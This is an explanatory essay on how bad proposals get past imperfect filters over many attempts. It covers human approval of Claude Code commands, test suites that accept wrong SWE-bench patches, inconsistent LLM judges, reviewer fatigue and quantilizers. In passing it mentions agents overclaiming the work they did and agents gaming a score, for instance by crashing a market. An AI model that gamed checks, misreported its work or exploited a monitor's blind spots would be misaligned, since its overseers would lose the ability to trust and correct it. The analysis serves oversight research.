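# What gets past an imperfect filter after many proposals

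## What are the generator, the filter and the miss rate?

In much work, a generator makes proposals and a filter accepts or rejects them. The filter might be an editor reading manuscripts, a bank clerk reading loan applications, or a suite of tests running on new code. Each of the two can be a person, a language model or an ordinary program. Machine-learning papers usually call the filter a verifier. Nearly all filters reject some good proposals and accept some bad ones, and a generator that can try thousands of times gives the filter thousands of chances to accept a bad one.

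A random generator draws every proposal independently from the same distribution. An adaptive generator changes its later proposals in response to the filter's earlier verdicts. The same basic quantities describe both, but with an adaptive generator their values can change from one round to the next.

### A person and a test suite

Anthropic's Claude Code is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it shows the developer a prompt to approve or reject an action before taking it. The model is the generator and the developer is the filter. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the longer plans the model proposes. We can't infer much from the 97% alone, since most commands are probably harmless.

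In an experiment, the company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even with a generous allowance for both, the filter misses far more dangerous commands than it catches.

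Software tests do the same job without a person. A unit test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected one. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a change to the code) for each problem, and the patch counts as a solution if it passes the project's tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 patches from thirty leading agents. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them.

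In one task, Django, a web framework, had to send a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text. A correct patch converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion still passed. A password stored as a number would have made all of them fail.

Some filters have no such gaps. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) contrasts unit tests and language-model judges with proof checkers, programs that accept a formal mathematical proof only if it is valid.

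### Good, bad and the rates

A proposal is good if it meets the standard the filter is there to enforce, and bad otherwise. That standard has to come from outside the filter, because if "good" meant "passes the tests", no test suite could miss a bad proposal. Research on automatic program repair calls a patch "plausible" if it passes a given test suite and "correct" if it meets the actual requirement (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*).

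The share of accepted patches that count as bad depends heavily on the standard used. By the stronger tests, about 20% of the accepted SWE-bench patches are bad. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written contributions. The Decoder reported that about half of those that passed the automated tests would not get into the real codebase, and that poor code quality was one of the reasons. Both standards are open to dispute. The maintainers approved only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had already merged. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked 60 Django patches that failed the stronger tests and relabelled eight as correct, mostly because the failing test checked for a detail of the official fix that was not in the problem description.

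Once somebody has fixed a standard, four rates describe what happens:

- The base rate, *b*, is the share of bad proposals among all those the generator makes.
- The pass rate, *r*, is the chance that the filter accepts a good proposal.
- The miss rate, *p*, is the chance that the filter accepts a bad proposal.
- The acceptance rate, *s*, is the share of all proposals, good and bad, that the filter accepts.

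Accepted proposals are either good ones that passed or bad ones that slipped by, so

*s* = (1 − *b*)*r* + *bp*.

The accepted error share is the share of accepted outputs that are bad:

accepted error share = *bp* / *s* = *bp* / [(1 − *b*)*r* + *bp*].

The accepted error share is easy to confuse with the miss rate because both have the number of accepted bad proposals as the numerator. The miss rate divides it by all bad proposals, and the accepted error share divides it by all accepted proposals. The 20% that Yu and colleagues found is an accepted error share, but the same data give a rough miss rate. Thirty agents attempted 500 tasks each, and the original tests accepted 11,041 of the 15,000 attempts and rejected 3,959. If all the rejected attempts were bad, and so were the 2,184 accepted attempts that failed the stronger tests, there were 6,143 bad attempts and the original tests missed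 36% of them. Wu and colleagues refuse to pool results across studies partly because of such differences in the denominator.

Shen and colleagues tested a different kind of filter, a language model that reviews patches. They had three Claude models each review 90 Django patches at three levels of effort. Pooled over all nine settings, the reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times out of 495 (*p* = 59%) and a correct one 288 times out of 315 (*r* = 91%). The researchers estimate that 16.7% of the Django patches reaching such a reviewer are wrong. With these values, the formula gives an accepted error share of about 11%, a modest improvement on 16.7%.

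A miss rate also depends on both the filter and the generator. Every wrong patch in that experiment had already passed the benchmark's tests, so the obvious failures were gone before the reviewers started. The same reviewers would presumably have had a lower miss rate on patches that hadn't been tested. We can define the evasiveness of a bad proposal as the chance that the filter accepts it. The miss rate is then the average evasiveness of the bad proposals that the generator makes.

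Evasiveness can vary widely from one proposal to the next. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of math problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges. A blind spot is a kind of bad proposal that a filter consistently accepts, such as the missing text conversion in Django.

### A running example

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 proposals. Of these, 700 are good and 285 are plainly bad. The remaining 15, which we call disguised, are bad in a way the filter can't detect. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

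| Kind of proposal | Number made | Chance of acceptance | Accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 700 | 90% | 630 |
| Plainly bad | 285 | 1% | 2.85 |
| Disguised bad | 15 | 99% | 14.85 |
| All | 1,000 | 64.8% | 647.7 |

The base rate is 300 bad proposals in 1,000, or 30%. The filter accepts 2.85 + 14.85 = 17.7 of those 300, so the miss rate is 5.9%. It accepts 647.7 of all 1,000 proposals, so the acceptance rate is 64.8% and the accepted error share is 17.7 / 647.7, or 2.7%.

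The filter stops 94% of the bad proposals and cuts their share from 30% to under 3%. Its 5.9% miss rate is an average, and no bad proposal in the example has an evasiveness near that figure. Each one has either a 1% or a 99% chance of getting past the filter.

### Why a miss is sometimes a "positive" and sometimes a "negative"

Papers on verifiers call a miss a false positive, but in spam filtering and disease screening it is called a false negative. Microsoft's guidance for mail administrators uses "false positive" for good mail marked as bad and "false negative" for bad mail that gets in. The US National Cancer Institute's dictionary of cancer terms uses "false-negative test result" for a test result that wrongly indicates a person does not have the disease.

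The clash arises because the tests are designed to detect different things. "Positive" means "this is correct" for a verifier, but "this is bad" for a spam filter or a cancer test.

| What happens | Rate | Verifier papers | Spam and disease screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter accepts a bad proposal (a miss) | *p* | False positive | False negative |
| The filter rejects a good proposal | 1 − *r* | False negative | False positive |

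Shen and colleagues avoid the problem by calling a miss a "false success" and the rejection of a correct patch a "false alarm". Papers also use different letters. Iyengar writes *p* for the chance that a proposal is correct, which is 1 − *b* in the notation above, and uses a verifier's "precision" to mean one minus the accepted error share.

### Adverse selection, with and without a seller

Economists use the term adverse selection for trade in which the goods on offer are disproportionately bad. According to Siegelman (2004), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, insurers coined the term for customers who act on private knowledge of their own risk. For example, someone who knows he will die tomorrow finds life insurance at the average price a very good deal.

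The best-known model, from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), is about used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad one. Buyers cannot tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for a good car, so owners of good cars keep them. The average quality on the market drops, buyers offer less, and more of the better cars leave the market.

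The market can vanish even when each car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times its quality to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. Buyers would refuse every other price for the same reason.

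A filter can give a similar result without any seller or private knowledge. Akerlof mentions that Indian households had to pick through rice from the bazaar because somebody had deliberately added stones of the same colour and shape as the grains. If the stones had instead got in by accident, in all colours and sizes, the cook would pick out the black ones and the big ones. The stones that reached the pot would be small and pale, as if somebody had chosen them to pass for rice.

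The running example works like the accidental stones. Disguised proposals are 5% of the bad proposals that the generator makes, but 84% of the bad ones that the filter accepts. The generator draws from a fixed distribution, without aiming at the blind spot, and the filter keeps what passes. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. The wrong patches that Shen and colleagues used were also ordinary mistakes by coding agents, with no attempt to deceive the reviewer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the same worry about research written by AI, whose errors may not resemble the human errors that reviewers know how to look for. The errors left after review could therefore be especially hard to find.

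In Akerlof's used-car market, the goods get worse overall because good cars leave. But a filter that accepts good proposals more readily than bad ones improves the pool, from 30% bad to 2.7% in the example. Selection is adverse only among the bad proposals, where the survivors are mostly those the filter is worst at spotting.

### Does anything bad get through, and how much of what gets through is bad?

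The accepted error share can be very low even when several dangerous commands get through. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the developer at the permission prompt approves 86% of the dangerous ones and 97% of the rest. After 10,000 prompts, the developer has approved about 9,700 commands, of which about nine are dangerous. The accepted error share is below 0.1%, but one of those nine commands may be enough to delete a company's database.

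For a benchmark, the share of accepted patches that are wrong matters most. A single wrong patch among hundreds hardly changes a score, but a 20% share changes it a lot. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under the stronger tests, and from first place to fifth.

More proposals raise the chance that something bad gets through but don't change the accepted error share. If the random generator of the running example makes 10,000 proposals instead of 1,000, the filter accepts about 177 bad ones instead of 17.7, and the accepted error share stays at 2.7%. The chance that something bad gets through depends on the miss rate and the number of bad proposals, while the accepted error share depends on the miss rate, *b* and *r*.

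## How likely is a bad proposal to get through after n attempts?

Suppose a generator makes *n* bad proposals and the filter accepts each with probability *p*. It rejects any one of them with probability 1 − *p*. If the verdicts are independent, it rejects all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Miss rate | Bad proposals needed for a 50% chance | Needed for a 95% chance |
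|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 5.9% (running example) | 12 | 50 |

As a rule of thumb for small *p*, the chance passes 50% after about 0.7/*p* bad proposals and 95% after about 3/*p*.

Most generators also make good proposals. If people use everything the filter accepts, a proposal does harm when it is bad (probability *b*) and the filter accepts it anyway (probability *p*). Both happen with probability *bp*, so the chance of at least one accepted bad proposal among *n* proposals of any kind is

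1 − (1 − *bp*)ⁿ.

In the running example, *bp* is 30% × 5.9%, or 1.77%. The chance that at least one bad proposal gets through is 16% after 10 proposals, 50% after 39 and 83% after 100. For the developer at the permission prompt, with one dangerous command in 1,000 and a miss rate of 86%, the chance is 8% after 100 prompts and 58% after 1,000.

When *nbp* is small, it approximates the exact formula well. For 10 proposals in the running example, it gives 17.7%, while the exact formula gives 16.4%. For 100 proposals it gives 1.77, which cannot be a probability but is still the average number of bad proposals the filter accepts.

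Unlike the exact formula, *nbp* is useful even when the attempts are not independent. The chance that at least one of several events happens is always between the largest of their individual chances and the sum of those chances, however the events depend on one another. A proof in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses these limits. For 10 proposals in the running example, the limits are 1.8% and 17.7%. The exact formula, which assumes independence, gives 16.4%, close to the upper limit. So when *nbp* is small, dependence between attempts can make a bad acceptance much less likely than the formula predicts, but hardly any more likely.

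### Stopping at the first acceptance

Many systems need only one output, so they generate proposals until the filter accepts one. A good proposal will often end the search before a bad one gets through.

The first attempt ends in a bad acceptance with probability *bp*. The generator makes a second attempt only if the filter rejected the first, which has probability 1 − *s*, so a bad acceptance on the second attempt has probability (1 − *s*)*bp*. On the third it has probability (1 − *s*)²*bp*, and so on. The sum over *n* attempts is

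(*bp* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ).

The first factor is the accepted error share, *bp*/*s*, and the second is the chance that the filter accepts anything within *n* attempts. The chance of a bad output therefore never exceeds *bp*/*s*, which is 2.7% in the running example, however many attempts the system allows.

| Attempts allowed | At least one bad output, using every acceptance | Bad output, stopping at the first acceptance |
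|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 16% | 2.7% |
| 39 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 83% | 2.7% |

Iyengar's Proposition 1 proves the corresponding result for good outputs. The probability of submitting a correct answer is (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ), where *a* = (1 − *b*)*r* is the chance that a proposal is both good and accepted. In the running example, this probability approaches 97.3% as *n* grows. The probabilities of a good and a bad output add up to 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ, and in the remaining cases the filter rejects every proposal.

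The proposition covers a system that draws all *n* proposals first and then picks one of the accepted ones at random. Iyengar proves it by giving each proposal a random arrival time, so that picking at random among the accepted proposals is the same as taking the one that arrived first. A system can therefore draw 100 proposals without adding to its risk if it uses only one accepted proposal, chosen at random. A different formula applies if the system picks the accepted proposal with the highest score.

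*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for bad outputs directly. It also covers a system that must deliver something, so it uses its last proposal even if the filter rejected it. This adds (1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻¹*b*(1 − *p*) to the chance of a bad output. With three attempts in the running example, the chance rises from 2.6% to 6.1%.

The 2.7% limit applies to a single task. Zhao and colleagues also consider a chain of steps in which each step builds on the one before, so one wrong step spoils the result. If every step ends at its first acceptance, a chain of *m* steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ, where *q* is the accepted error share. At 2.7% per step, a chain of 25 steps has a 50% chance of failing. Those 25 acceptances take about 39 proposals on average, and the risk also reaches 50% at 39 proposals when people use every acceptance. Stopping early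 helps because it limits how many outputs people use, but each accepted output is still as likely to be bad.

### A generator that is always wrong

If every proposal is bad, then *b* = 1, the acceptance rate *s* equals *p*, and the limit *bp*/*s* is 100%. The chance of a bad output within *n* attempts is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 100% as *n* grows. The search ends only when the filter mistakenly accepts a proposal, which takes 17 attempts on average at the running example's miss rate of 5.9%.

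*Odds Law* (2026) gives the same result in a more general form. The chance that a filter accepts something within *T* rounds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵀ, where *q* is the acceptance rate per round. If no candidates are correct, *q* is the miss rate.

This matters when somebody uses a filter to test whether a generator can do a task. If a model gets 50 attempts at a problem it cannot solve, and the checker misses 5.9% of wrong answers, the model will appear to solve the problem 95% of the time. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats an occasional acceptance as insufficient evidence of capability whenever a false answer can pass. This error is ruled out only if *p* is exactly zero, as it is for a sound proof checker.

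### When some series of attempts are riskier than others

The formulas hold even when some bad proposals are more likely to be accepted than others. In the running example, some have a 1% chance of acceptance and others 99%. A random generator draws each proposal independently, so each one has a 1.77% chance of being both bad and accepted, regardless of earlier results.

The formula goes wrong when the attempts share something that raises or lowers all their chances together. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives an example that can be adapted to filters. Suppose half of all test suites miss every bad patch and the other half miss none. The average miss rate is 50%, so the formula predicts a 75% chance that at least one of two bad patches will get through. But both patches face the same test suite, so either both pass or neither does. The true chance is 50%, and it stays at 50% even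 after a thousand patches.

The curve 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ rises steeply at first and then flattens out, so by Jensen's inequality the average of its values is never greater than its value at the average. Bay and Yearick (2026) use this in *When More Sampling Hurts* to prove the general result that putting the average chance into the formula gives an upper bound. For two or more attempts, the bound is exact only if every series has the same chance. The wider the spread around a given average, the larger the overestimate.

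The overestimate can be large in practice. Iyengar measured how often a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved 128 competition math problems. The arithmetic is the same for right answers as for bad proposals that get past a filter. The model solved the average problem 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten tries. The solve rates measured for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

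More attempts narrow the gap, but slowly. After 10,000 tries per problem, the model had solved 98% of the problems at least once. If its chance had been 27% on every problem, 13 tries would have been enough. By the same logic, a filter that is strong on most tasks and weak on a few will block bad proposals for many more attempts than its average miss rate suggests. With enough attempts, though, a bad proposal will get through any filter whose miss rate is above zero.

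For a filter, a success is a bad proposal that gets through, so the average's overestimate of the chance of success is pessimistic. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) applies the same inequality to repeated security assessments and calls the average "optimistic", because a success in that setting is a correct finding.

Attempts at the same problem seem to be close to independent. Bay and Yearick used a small model's answers to 500 math problems, with 256 answers per problem in each of five sessions. Pooled over all problems, the correctness of two answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.40. Nearly all of this correlation came from some problems being harder than others. For a given problem, the success rate hardly changed from one session to the next (a correlation of 0.0007). So the formula should work well for a single problem if *p* and *b* are the rates for that problem.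 However, this is evidence about how a model produces right answers, not about how a filter makes mistakes. Iyengar also warns that his formula leaves out duplicate and near-duplicate answers, which could bias it when *n* is large.

### Submitting the same item again

A generator can also submit the same proposal many times. If the filter is deterministic, like most test suites, it gives the same verdict every time. With a miss rate of 5.9%, a randomly chosen bad proposal has a 5.9% chance of getting through, whether the generator submits it once or ten times.

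If the filter's verdicts vary, resubmitting a bad proposal makes it more likely to get through. In the running example, a bad proposal submitted ten times, with a fresh verdict each time, gets through 14% of the time. There is a 5% chance that it is disguised, in which case it almost certainly passes. Otherwise, each submission has a 1% chance of passing. With ten different bad proposals, the chance that at least one gets through rises to 46%, because each has its own chance of being disguised.

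Language models used as judges fall somewhere in between. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used a judge model to decide whether reports by AI agents admitted that the agents had not looked at all the files they were supposed to check. The model judged each of 774 cases eight times from identical input and gave the same verdict all eight times in 705 of them (91%). Resubmitting the same report would have been pointless in most of those 705 cases, but it could eventually have produced a different verdict in the other 69.

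Other judges are less consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials. Those judges were choosing between two answers, which probably produces more close calls than accepting or rejecting one. Setting the randomness to zero does not always make a judge consistent. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models each graded 15 bar-exam answers three times at that setting, and only one was effectively deterministic.

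### When the reviewer gets tired

A human reviewer can get worse over a session, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

Psychologists have studied this kind of decline since the 1940s, when Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals missed more of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the later research, which has not settled whether observers become less able to tell a signal from background noise or just more reluctant to report one. In a filter, greater reluctance to object would raise both the miss rate *p* and the pass rate *r*, while poorer discrimination would raise *p* without the benefit of a higher *r*.

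Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. This looks like fading attention, but the study did not directly measure code quality. If the agents improved, the approval rate would have risen because *b* fell, with no change in *p*.

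The largest study found no decline in detection. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the mammograms of more than a million women, read by 360 experts. The share of cancers that the experts caught stayed the same over 200 consecutive cases, while the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th case. In the terms used here, *p* was flat and *r* went up. These specialists set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted, so their working conditions were very different from those of a paid tester reviewing prompts for somebody else's project.

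If *p* does rise during a session, the average miss rate underestimates the risk, the opposite of the error with the test suites. If a reviewer never misses the first bad proposal and always misses the second, the average miss rate is again 50% and the formula predicts a 75% risk, but a bad proposal is certain to get through. In general, for independent attempts with a given average chance of a miss, the risk is lowest when all the chances are equal, which follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means.

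This effect is negligible when dangers are rare. The timing of the measurement of *p* matters far more. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer goes through 1,000 prompts. The developer misses dangerous commands at about the testers' rates, which were 83% in the first fifty prompts and 95% after that. The chance of approving at least one dangerous command is then 61%, and using the average miss rate gives the same answer to the nearest percentage point. Using a miss rate measured only on fresh reviewers would give 56%.

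## Which bad outputs survive when the generator does not learn?

Filtering the proposals of a random generator is rejection sampling. In 1951, von Neumann described it in *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* as a way for a computer to produce random numbers that follow any desired curve.

A program can draw random numbers between 0 and 1 so that each comes up in proportion to the height of a curve. It first scales the curve so that its highest point is at most 1. It then separately draws two numbers, *X* and *Y*, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. If *Y* is at or below the curve's height at *X*, the program keeps *X*. Otherwise, it discards both and draws again. A number survives 80% of the time where the curve's height is 0.8 and 20% of the time where it is 0.2. A number at the 0.8 height is therefore four times as common among the survivors as one at the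 0.2 height, although both were equally common among the proposals.

Von Neumann also used rejection to get fair tosses from a biased coin. You toss the coin twice, start over if both tosses match, and otherwise use the first toss as the result. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads-tails and tails-heads each have a 9% chance, so the result is fair. Discarding the other 82% of pairs removes the bias from the results without changing the coin.

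Von Neumann chose the chances of acceptance to get the output he wanted. Nobody chooses them for a test suite or a tired reviewer, but the arithmetic is the same. Let *D*(*x*) be the share of proposals that are of kind *x*, and *e*(*x*) the chance that the filter accepts one of them (for a bad proposal, this is its evasiveness). A proposal is both of kind *x* and accepted with probability *D*(*x*)*e*(*x*). These probabilities add up to the acceptance rate *s* over all kinds, so the share of kind *x* among accepted outputs is

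*A*(*x*) = *D*(*x*) × *e*(*x*) / *s*.

A system that stops at its first acceptance has the same output distribution, by the same sum that gave *bp*/*s* for bad outputs.

The enrichment of a kind *x* is its share of accepted outputs divided by its share of proposals. This equals *e*(*x*)/*s*, where *e*(*x*) is the rate at which the filter accepts *x* and *s* is the rate at which it accepts proposals overall. A kind becomes more common after filtering if *e*(*x*) is greater than *s*.

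| Kind | Share of proposals | Chance of acceptance | Enrichment | Share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | 90% | 1.39 | 97.3% |
| Plainly bad | 28.5% | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4% |
| Disguised bad | 1.5% | 99% | 1.53 | 2.3% |

### Why more proposals don't change the mix

The accepted error share stays at 2.7% however long the run, because the formula for *A*(*x*) does not contain *n*, the number of proposals. More proposals only bring the share in a given batch closer to that figure. In the running example, about two in three batches of 1,000 proposals have an accepted error share between 2.1% and 3.4%. With 100,000 proposals per batch, the range shrinks to 2.67–2.80%. Finding 2.1% bad outputs in one small batch and 3.4% in the next is therefore little reason to think the generator has changed.

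This holds as long as the generator, the filter and the mix of tasks stay the same. If a system makes more attempts at hard tasks than at easy ones, the mix changes over time, and the share of errors among its accepted outputs can change too.

### From 5% of the bad proposals to 84% of the bad outputs

Filtering raises the share of disguised proposals in the whole pool only from 1.5% to 2.3%, but it raises their share of the bad outputs from 5% to 84%. Their number falls slightly, from 15 to 14.85 on average. Their share of the bad outputs grows because the filter removes 282 of the 285 plainly bad proposals.

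The same formula works within the bad class, with the miss rate *p* in place of *s*. Disguised proposals are enriched by a factor of 0.99/0.059, or 16.8, so they go from 5% of the bad proposals to 84% of the bad proposals that pass the filter.

Dividing the formula for one kind by the formula for another cancels *s*. The ratio between two kinds among accepted outputs is therefore their ratio among proposals multiplied by the ratio of their chances of acceptance. There are 700 good proposals for every 15 disguised ones, and the filter readily accepts both kinds, so it barely changes that ratio. Even if the filter caught every plainly bad proposal, the accepted error share would fall only from 2.7% to 2.3%. The remaining errors would all be disguised, so the average error would be harder to find.

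The enrichment also appears in real verdicts. Iyengar treats eight language-model judges as a single filter by picking one at random for each verdict. This filter accepts 50.7% of the wrong answers on a set of math problems. A third of the wrong answers are each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, which gives each of them at least a 75% chance of passing. These answers therefore make up about half or more of the wrong answers that get through. The shift is smaller than in the running example because such a lenient filter also lets through many of the other wrong answers.

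All of this can happen without the generator learning or intending anything. Yet an auditor who saw only the accepted outputs would find that five errors in six are of the kind the filter can't detect, and might well suspect the generator of hiding its mistakes. To check, the auditor would need a sample of proposals taken before filtering. If disguised proposals were 5% of the bad ones both early and late in the run, the filter alone would explain the pattern, whereas a rising share would be evidence of learning.

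### Running the same filter twice

In the running example, the filter misses 5.9% of bad proposals. Running it again on the proposals it accepted stops only 17% of the remaining bad ones. The second run would stop 94% of them if every bad proposal had the same 5.9% chance of passing.

To see why, consider the average evasiveness of the bad proposals that survive the first run. A bad proposal with evasiveness *e* survives with probability *e*, so the average over survivors has to weight each proposal by its own evasiveness:

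average evasiveness of survivors = (average of *e*²) / (average of *e*).

The average of *e* is *p*. The variance of *e*, written Var, is the average of *e*² minus *p*², so the average of *e*² is *p*² + Var. Dividing by *p* gives

average evasiveness of survivors = *p* + Var/*p*.

In the running example, the average of *e*² is 5% × 0.99² + 95% × 0.01², or 0.0491. Subtracting 0.059² leaves a variance of 0.0456. The formula then gives 0.059 + 0.0456/0.059, or 0.83, so 83% of the surviving bad proposals pass a second run.

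The same weighting makes classes seem bigger to students than they are on average. If a college has one lecture with 190 students and nine seminars with ten each, the average class has 28 students. But the average student sits in a class of 132, because most students are in the lecture.

The table follows the running example's 1,000 proposals through three runs, assuming the filter gives a fresh verdict each time. The last column shows the results you would expect if you applied the 5.9% miss rate to every run.

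| Runs passed | Good proposals left | Bad proposals left | Share bad | Share bad expected from the 5.9% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 300 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 630 | 17.7 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 567 | 14.7 | 2.5% | 0.18% |
| 3 | 510 | 14.6 | 2.8% | 0.01% |

The second run removes three bad proposals and 63 good ones. The third run makes the pool slightly worse than it was after the first. By then nearly all the bad proposals left are disguised, and the filter accepts 99% of those but only 90% of good proposals.

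How much a second run helps depends on the variance in evasiveness. If all bad proposals are equally evasive, Var is zero, the survivors have an average evasiveness of *p*, and the second run works as well as the first. At the opposite extreme, a deterministic filter gives each bad proposal an evasiveness of either 0 or 1. Var then equals *p*(1 − *p*), and the formula gives 100%, since everything that passed once will pass again.

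Iyengar covers the cases in between by giving each wrong answer its own chance of acceptance, drawn from a Beta distribution (a family of distributions over values between 0 and 1). For one simulated verifier, on a task with a 10% miss rate, these chances have a variance of 0.018. A second run of the verifier would therefore pass 28% of the wrong answers that survived the first, nearly three times the original rate.

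Engineers found the same variance in the 1980s while studying systems that run several separately written programs in case one fails. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), at NASA, modelled how such programs fail together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that, in their model, some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written independently will not fail independently. The combined system is then less reliable, on average, than independence would suggest, and "everything depends upon a key variance term".

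The same result applies to filters, with bad proposals as the inputs and acceptance as the failure. Two runs both accept a random bad proposal with probability *p*² + Var. Dividing by *p*, the probability that the first run accepts it, again gives *p* + Var/*p* as the probability that the second run accepts a bad proposal the first accepted. A different filter in the second run does better only to the extent that it tends to accept different bad proposals.

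### How far can a filter tilt the output?

There is a limit on enrichment that applies to every filter, however bad its blind spots are. The enrichment of a kind is *e*(*x*)/*s*, and *e*(*x*) is a probability, so it can't be more than 1. Therefore

*A*(*x*) ≤ *D*(*x*) / *s*.

Filtering can make a kind of output at most 1/*s* times as common as it was among the proposals. In the running example, the limit is 1/0.648, or 1.54, and disguised proposals become 1.53 times as common. Among bad outputs alone, the limit is 1/*p*, or 16.9.

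The limit is useful because it requires no knowledge of the filter's blind spots. Suppose one proposal in a million would cause a disaster, and nobody knows whether the filter can recognise it. If the filter accepts 64.8% of proposals, at most 1.54 in a million accepted outputs would cause a disaster.

The guarantee weakens as the acceptance rate *s* falls. If *s* is 0.1%, the limit is 1,000, and up to one accepted output in a thousand could be a disaster. Acceptance rates are low when good proposals are rare or the pass mark is high, so the guarantee is weakest on hard problems.

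The problem can be severe when good proposals are rare. In one example, a generator makes a million proposals, of which 500 are good, 500 are disguised and 999,000 are plainly bad. The filter accepts good and disguised proposals at the same rates as before, but it now accepts only one in 20,000 plainly bad ones, a much smaller share than before.

| Kind | Number made | Chance of acceptance | Accepted, on average |
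|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| Plainly bad | 999,000 | 0.005% | 50 |
| Disguised bad | 500 | 99% | 495 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.0995% | 995 |

This filter rejects 99.95% of bad proposals, yet 55% of what it accepts is bad. Disguised proposals rise from one in 2,000 proposals to about half of the output, a 995-fold enrichment against a limit of 1,005. The share of accepted proposals that are bad can't be inferred from the 0.05% miss rate alone, because it depends on how many good proposals there are relative to disguised ones.

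The same limit means that a filter alone can make a kind of output 1,000 times as common only if it rejects at least 999 of every 1,000 proposals. Von Neumann noted the same problem in his method, which becomes inefficient when the desired curve has a high, narrow peak.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a proposal for safer AI agents on the same limit. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action will exploit any mistake in the scoring. An agent told to make money on the stock market, for example, might crash the market in the process. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would likely take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top few, for example the top 10% or 1%.

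In a quantilizer, the proposals are the ordinary actions, and the filter accepts only those in the top fraction *q*, so the acceptance rate *s* is *q*. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves the matching limit, that a quantilizer picks no action with more than 1/*q* times its original probability.

Suppose each action does some amount of harm, zero or more, that the score leaves out. Each action becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely, so the expected harm grows by a factor of at most 1/*q*. Picking from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as picking from the ordinary actions, and picking from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

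Taylor also proved that no other method with this guarantee gets a higher expected score. The hidden cost might fall entirely on a single action, so a guarantee that covers every possible cost must cap the probability of each action at 1/*q* times its original value. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under that cap because it gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

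The guarantee fails if the hidden part of an action's value can also be a large benefit. Suppose actions outside the top 10% have a hidden benefit of 1 each and those in the top 10% have a hidden cost of 9. The ordinary actions break even on average, but a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% loses 9 every time. Both numbers could be a million times larger, so the loss has no limit. Carey shows that when hidden benefits are unlimited, only imitating the ordinary actions keeps a guarantee.

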